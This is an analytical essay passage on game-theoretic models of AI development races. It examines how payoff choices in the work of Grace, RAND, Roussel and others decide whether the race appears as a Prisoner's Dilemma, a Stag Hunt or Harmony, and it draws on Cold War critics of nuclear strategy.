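Labels can influence readers too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the standard names for the payoffs, in which developing alone brings the "temptation payoff" and refraining alone the "sucker's payoff", a name that can make refraining look foolish. Grace objects to another standard term, "defection", because some people had told her that campaigning for slower AI progress would mean defecting against AI researchers who were friends of the safety community. She replied that the word has moral connotations that such a campaign does not deserve,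 and compared this use of it to describing every evening with friends as cheating on your partner. In a matrix with two states, though, the state that develops AI is the defector. The term can therefore count against either side of the debate, depending on who the players are.

### The dispute over Grace's payoffs

Grace drew three matrices to question whether AI development is an arms race. In all of them, developing lowers a player's payoff by 1. In the arms race, a player who develops alone takes everything the other owns, which is worth 10. In what she calls the "suicide race", any development destroys everything both players own. In the "safety-or-suicide race", each of these outcomes has a 50 percent chance, so the payoffs are halfway between those of the other two games.

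| Grace's game | Chance of doom | Both refrain | Develop alone | Both develop | Refrain alone | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0% | 0 | 9 | −1 | −10 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 50% | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 | Stag Hunt |
| Suicide race | 100% | 0 | −11 | −11 | −10 | Harmony |

Players in the suicide race don't need a treaty to refrain from building AI. Grace compares this to the whole world coordinating on not eating sand, which works because almost nobody would gain by eating it. If AI were as dangerous as this game assumes, good information might be enough to stop people building it.

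In the safety-or-suicide race, she says, a player wants to do whatever the other is doing. This holds if the player knows the other's choice. A player who has to guess gains 1 by refraining if the other refrains and loses 4 if the other develops, so it should refrain only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will refrain.

The same arithmetic gives a Prisoner's Dilemma for any chance of doom below 45 percent, a Stag Hunt between 45 and 90 percent, and Harmony above that. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. With her payoffs, that forecast gives a Prisoner's Dilemma, the arms race she was questioning. But she says all the parameters are "made up", and that the downside of extinction is not ten times the cost of the research. If the loss from extinction is set at 100 instead of 10, a 10 percent chance of extinction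 is enough to give a Stag Hunt, in which developing alone is worth −2, developing together −11, and refraining alone −19. Grace concluded that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race, and the sensitivity of her matrices to one number supports this.

Carl Shulman, who had co-written the first formal model of an AI race, objected in a comment to the payoffs in Grace's matrix. He thought policymakers and most AI experts considered the dangers too speculative to outweigh the gains from rapid progress. He also thought they were much more enthusiastic about those gains, and rival powers more afraid of each other, than the payoffs implied.

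Her matrices do leave out the gains. The only thing a player can win is the other player's property. Suppose safe AI also brings both players a benefit, whoever builds it, and the chance of doom stays at 50 percent:

| Shared benefit of safe AI | Both refrain | Develop alone | Both develop | Refrain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −6 | −10 | Stag Hunt |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −8 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
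| 16 | 0 | 7 | 2 | −2 | Deadlock |

The game changes when the benefit passes 2 and again when it passes 12. A benefit worth a fifth of what each player owns is enough to remove the Stag Hunt, even if the chance of doom is 50 percent. Greater fear of the rival has a smaller effect. If the loss from defeat is 20 instead of 10 and there is no shared benefit, the game is still a Stag Hunt, but each player has to be 90 percent sure, instead of 80, that the other will refrain before refraining too.

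The LessWrong post is open to the same criticism. In a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author predicted that governments would start to weigh longer lives at about the same time as extinction. If so, a matrix that counts extinction among a state's payoffs should also count longer lives, which raise the risk threshold.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Shulman was overstating what anyone knew about policymakers and voters. His informal polling of Uber drivers and people on social media, which he called a terrible sample, suggested that many were afraid of AI and wanted it to slow down. Shulman answered that public concern about AI seemed weak compared with concern about climate change and nuclear war, and that countries still burned fossil fuels and kept their nuclear weapons. Another commenter noted that genetically modified crops had met weaker opposition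 than fossil fuels and had still slowed, perhaps because the economy did not yet depend on them.

Grace and Shulman were partly answering different questions. Her matrices show what would be in the players' interests if AI is as dangerous as she supposes, while his objection is about what the players believed in December 2022, which matters more for predicting what they will do. A government that expects large gains and little danger will develop AI even if it is in a Stag Hunt, and will continue until someone changes its mind. Opinion also seems to have shifted since then, as company heads have recently called for pacing.

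In her 2026 essay on the "Trojan horse race", Grace distinguishes whether companies are racing to build AI from whether racing is in their interests. She imagines chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their play doesn't make it a chess tournament. Companies that rush to build AI may likewise be misjudging their own interests. She thinks this matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications require that racing be in the players' interests, and the fact that they are racing doesn't show this.

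She then pictures cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that the others will get the treasure first. She says it is an open question whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. But readers know how the original story ended, so the image favours caution before anyone has estimated a probability, much as the term "arms race" favours speed.

Grace's 2022 essay also includes a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety has no chance of winning. The player should still put everything into safety, because half of that work also protects the rival's system. This result depends on the rival using the work, and a friend of Grace's doubted that it would. Still, the example shows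 that a choice between developing and refraining leaves out the option of making the other side's AI safer.

### Testing a claim of neutrality

Abraham and colleagues at RAND describe their framework as "mathematically neutral". Their inequality compares the reward for getting ahead with the added danger, and it favours neither side. Depending on the numbers readers supply, the result is either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. However, the title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, mentions only the Prisoner's Dilemma and calls the situation a race.

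The assumption that AGI will arrive whatever the countries do has larger consequences, because it can make a poor outcome look like a success. Suppose AGI brings a further expected loss of 7 to each country in the earlier RAND example of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A perfectly enforced treaty would then improve each country's payoff from −2 to −1, but the table omits a world without AGI, which would be worth 0 to both. RAND's assumption is reasonable if nobody can prevent AGI, but that forecast is disputed.

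Roussel and colleagues argue that self-interested states could keep a moratorium, but their model favours that conclusion by assuming that a state that pauses and then wins is certain to keep control of its system. If that state instead has a 5 percent chance of losing control, and racing still brings the same gain in speed, the harm *C* at which pausing becomes the best response to the other state's pause rises from 1.6 to about 2.7 for equal states. With a 10 percent chance, it rises to about 6. At 15 percent, pausing no longer makes anyone safer, so no value of *C* makes it the best response.

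Another assumption, that a rival can still win during a pause, makes pausing harder to defend. A modeller who cared only about justifying a pause could have assumed a ban under which nobody builds superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues have ties to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. RAND has worked for the American military since its early years. These connections are a reason to check the assumptions, but they do not show that any assumption is wrong. People who think AI is dangerous tend to join or work with organisations that agree, so their assumptions would match the organisation's position even if everyone were honest.

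A modeller's motive is also hard to infer from the direction of their choices. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum changed their payoffs twice, and both changes weakened the case for racing. A modeller biased against racing would make such changes, but so would one who had concluded that racing is dangerous and the prize smaller than people think.

Inconsistent assumptions are better evidence that a modeller's preferences shaped the matrix. A modeller might treat superintelligence as powerful enough to defeat a nuclear state when estimating the prize, but as a fairly ordinary machine when estimating the danger. Another might reject a speculative forecast of extinction but accept an equally speculative forecast of permanent dictatorship. It is also suspicious if a modeller leaves out the value at which the conclusion reverses when it would be easy to calculate. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al.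 both say when their games change, which makes their arguments easier to challenge.

Even a careful modeller cannot avoid some judgements. For example, every modeller has to decide whether future people count, because leaving them out of the matrix is also a decision.

### Rapoport and Green

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who ran many experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, made a similar complaint about Cold War strategy in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He argued that strategists lacked the numbers they needed to calculate a rational nuclear policy. People can estimate the probability of an event that happens often, but there was no record of nuclear wars to count. Nor could anyone measure the deaths of millions on the same scale as a political gain. A strategist who filled in the numbers anyway made personal values look like findings.

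Rapoport also worried about how strategic thinking affects the people who practise it. A strategist asks how to do better against an opponent, and so tends to take the opponent's hostility for granted. The strategist never asks whether it is right to threaten millions of people at all. Rapoport doubted that anyone could combine this way of thinking with conscience simply by adding moral penalties to the payoffs.

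He did not reject game theory, though. He valued the Prisoner's Dilemma because he thought it showed the limits of self-interested strategy.

In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green argued that American theorists of nuclear deterrence made their work look scientific, while their conclusions depended on untested political assumptions. They assumed a deeply hostile Soviet Union and gave little serious attention to disarmament. Their technical language made it harder for ordinary citizens to object.

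An example, which is not Green's, shows how an assumption of hostility can settle the result. Suppose a country's payoff is -1 if it keeps its nuclear weapons. If it gives them up, its payoff is 0 if its rival leaves it alone and -10 if its rival attacks. Keeping them is better if the chance of attack is above 10 percent. A planner who believes the rival is implacable might put that chance at 50 percent, and one who thinks the rival is mostly frightened might put it at 5 percent. The first would then favour keeping the weapons and the second giving them up, because of what each already believed about the rival.

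Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, defended strategic analysis against Rapoport and other critics in *Sin and Games in America* (1964). He argued that they had greatly exaggerated formal game theory's influence on strategy. His argument is a weaker defence of recent papers on AI, in which the main argument often depends on the matrix.

Game theorists also point out that their theory doesn't require players to be selfish or hostile. A payoff can include concern for the other side's citizens, and a player who cares enough about them will refrain. Thomas Schelling had already moved beyond games of pure conflict in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he studied opponents who share an interest in avoiding war. So particular modellers chose to assume hostility, which Green could accept, since he was criticising how the theory was used.

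Another reply is that refusing to write down numbers does not avoid the judgement. A government that keeps its weapons, or develops AI, has accepted some risk for some benefit whether or not anyone calculates it. Critics can at least dispute a published −4. I think this is the best of the replies, but it applies only to what the modeller writes down. Readers can dispute a visible payoff far more easily than they can notice a missing player or option, and missing options were a large part of Green's complaint.

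### Making the choices visible

Publishing a map of every game a model can produce makes it harder for the modeller to hide a convenient choice of numbers. The *r* and *k* map does this for Conitzer's game, and the LessWrong post has an interactive version in an appendix. Its author acknowledges in a comment that the map contains a zone of Deadlock when risk is very low and the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing. The post does not highlight that zone because it doesn't affect the threshold under discussion, but a reader who favours racing can find it on the map.

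A map can still mislead, because the size of a region depends on the range the modeller chooses for each axis. If *k* is 1 and the axis for *r* runs from 0 to 2, Deadlock and the Prisoner's Dilemma each fill a quarter of the map and Harmony fills half. If the axis runs to 10, Harmony fills 90 percent and the other two fill 5 percent each. Neither map shows how likely any value of *r* is. A map also includes only the quantities in the model, so no setting of RAND's parameters will produce a world without AGI.

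Using rankings instead of numbers avoids false precision. Rapoport and Melvin Guyer showed in 1966 that there are only 78 distinct two-player games with two choices each, if each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. A modeller can ask which of these fits without claiming that catastrophe is exactly 29 times as bad as winning is good. But someone still has to rank a gamble on AI against mutual restraint, and that ranking depends on the numbers the modeller has left out. Rankings also hide how weak a preference is. At a *p* of 10 percent, developing alone is worth 0.1 if catastrophe scores −8 and −0.1 if it scores −10. These scores produce opposite rankings, even though a player with either score is nearly indifferent.

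Modellers can also get the payoffs from the players, as Plous tried to do with politicians during the Cold War. For AI, this could help settle the disagreement between Shulman and Habryka about what policymakers want. It might be easier to ask officials what risk of catastrophe they would accept to win, and work out *D* from the answer, than to ask for *D* directly. But officials have reasons to misstate their preferences to a rival, and many may have no settled view. In the discussion of Grace's essay, one commenter wanted any public poll to present counterarguments too, because support for an expensive programme can collapse once a question mentions higher taxes. Even honest answers would only show what the players want, and someone who thinks those preferences are reckless would still need a different matrix to work out what the players should do.

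The last remedy is to let opponents draw each other's matrices. Rapoport's *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) similarly advises each side in a debate to state the other's position to the other's satisfaction, and then to say under what conditions it would be right. The defence official and the philosopher could each draw the other's matrix until the other accepted it. They would then find that they agree about *p*, and that the official's case for developing alone fails if catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. They could then argue about whether it is that bad, and about whether future generations should count.

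Opponents might never agree. The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could summarise each other's arguments well, but their forecasts stayed far apart. Opponents can also share an assumption that neither thinks to question. An American who wants to race China and an American who wants a treaty with China will probably both draw a table with two players. Someone from a country that has no advanced AI industry but would face the same risk of extinction is more likely to ask why there isn't a third player.
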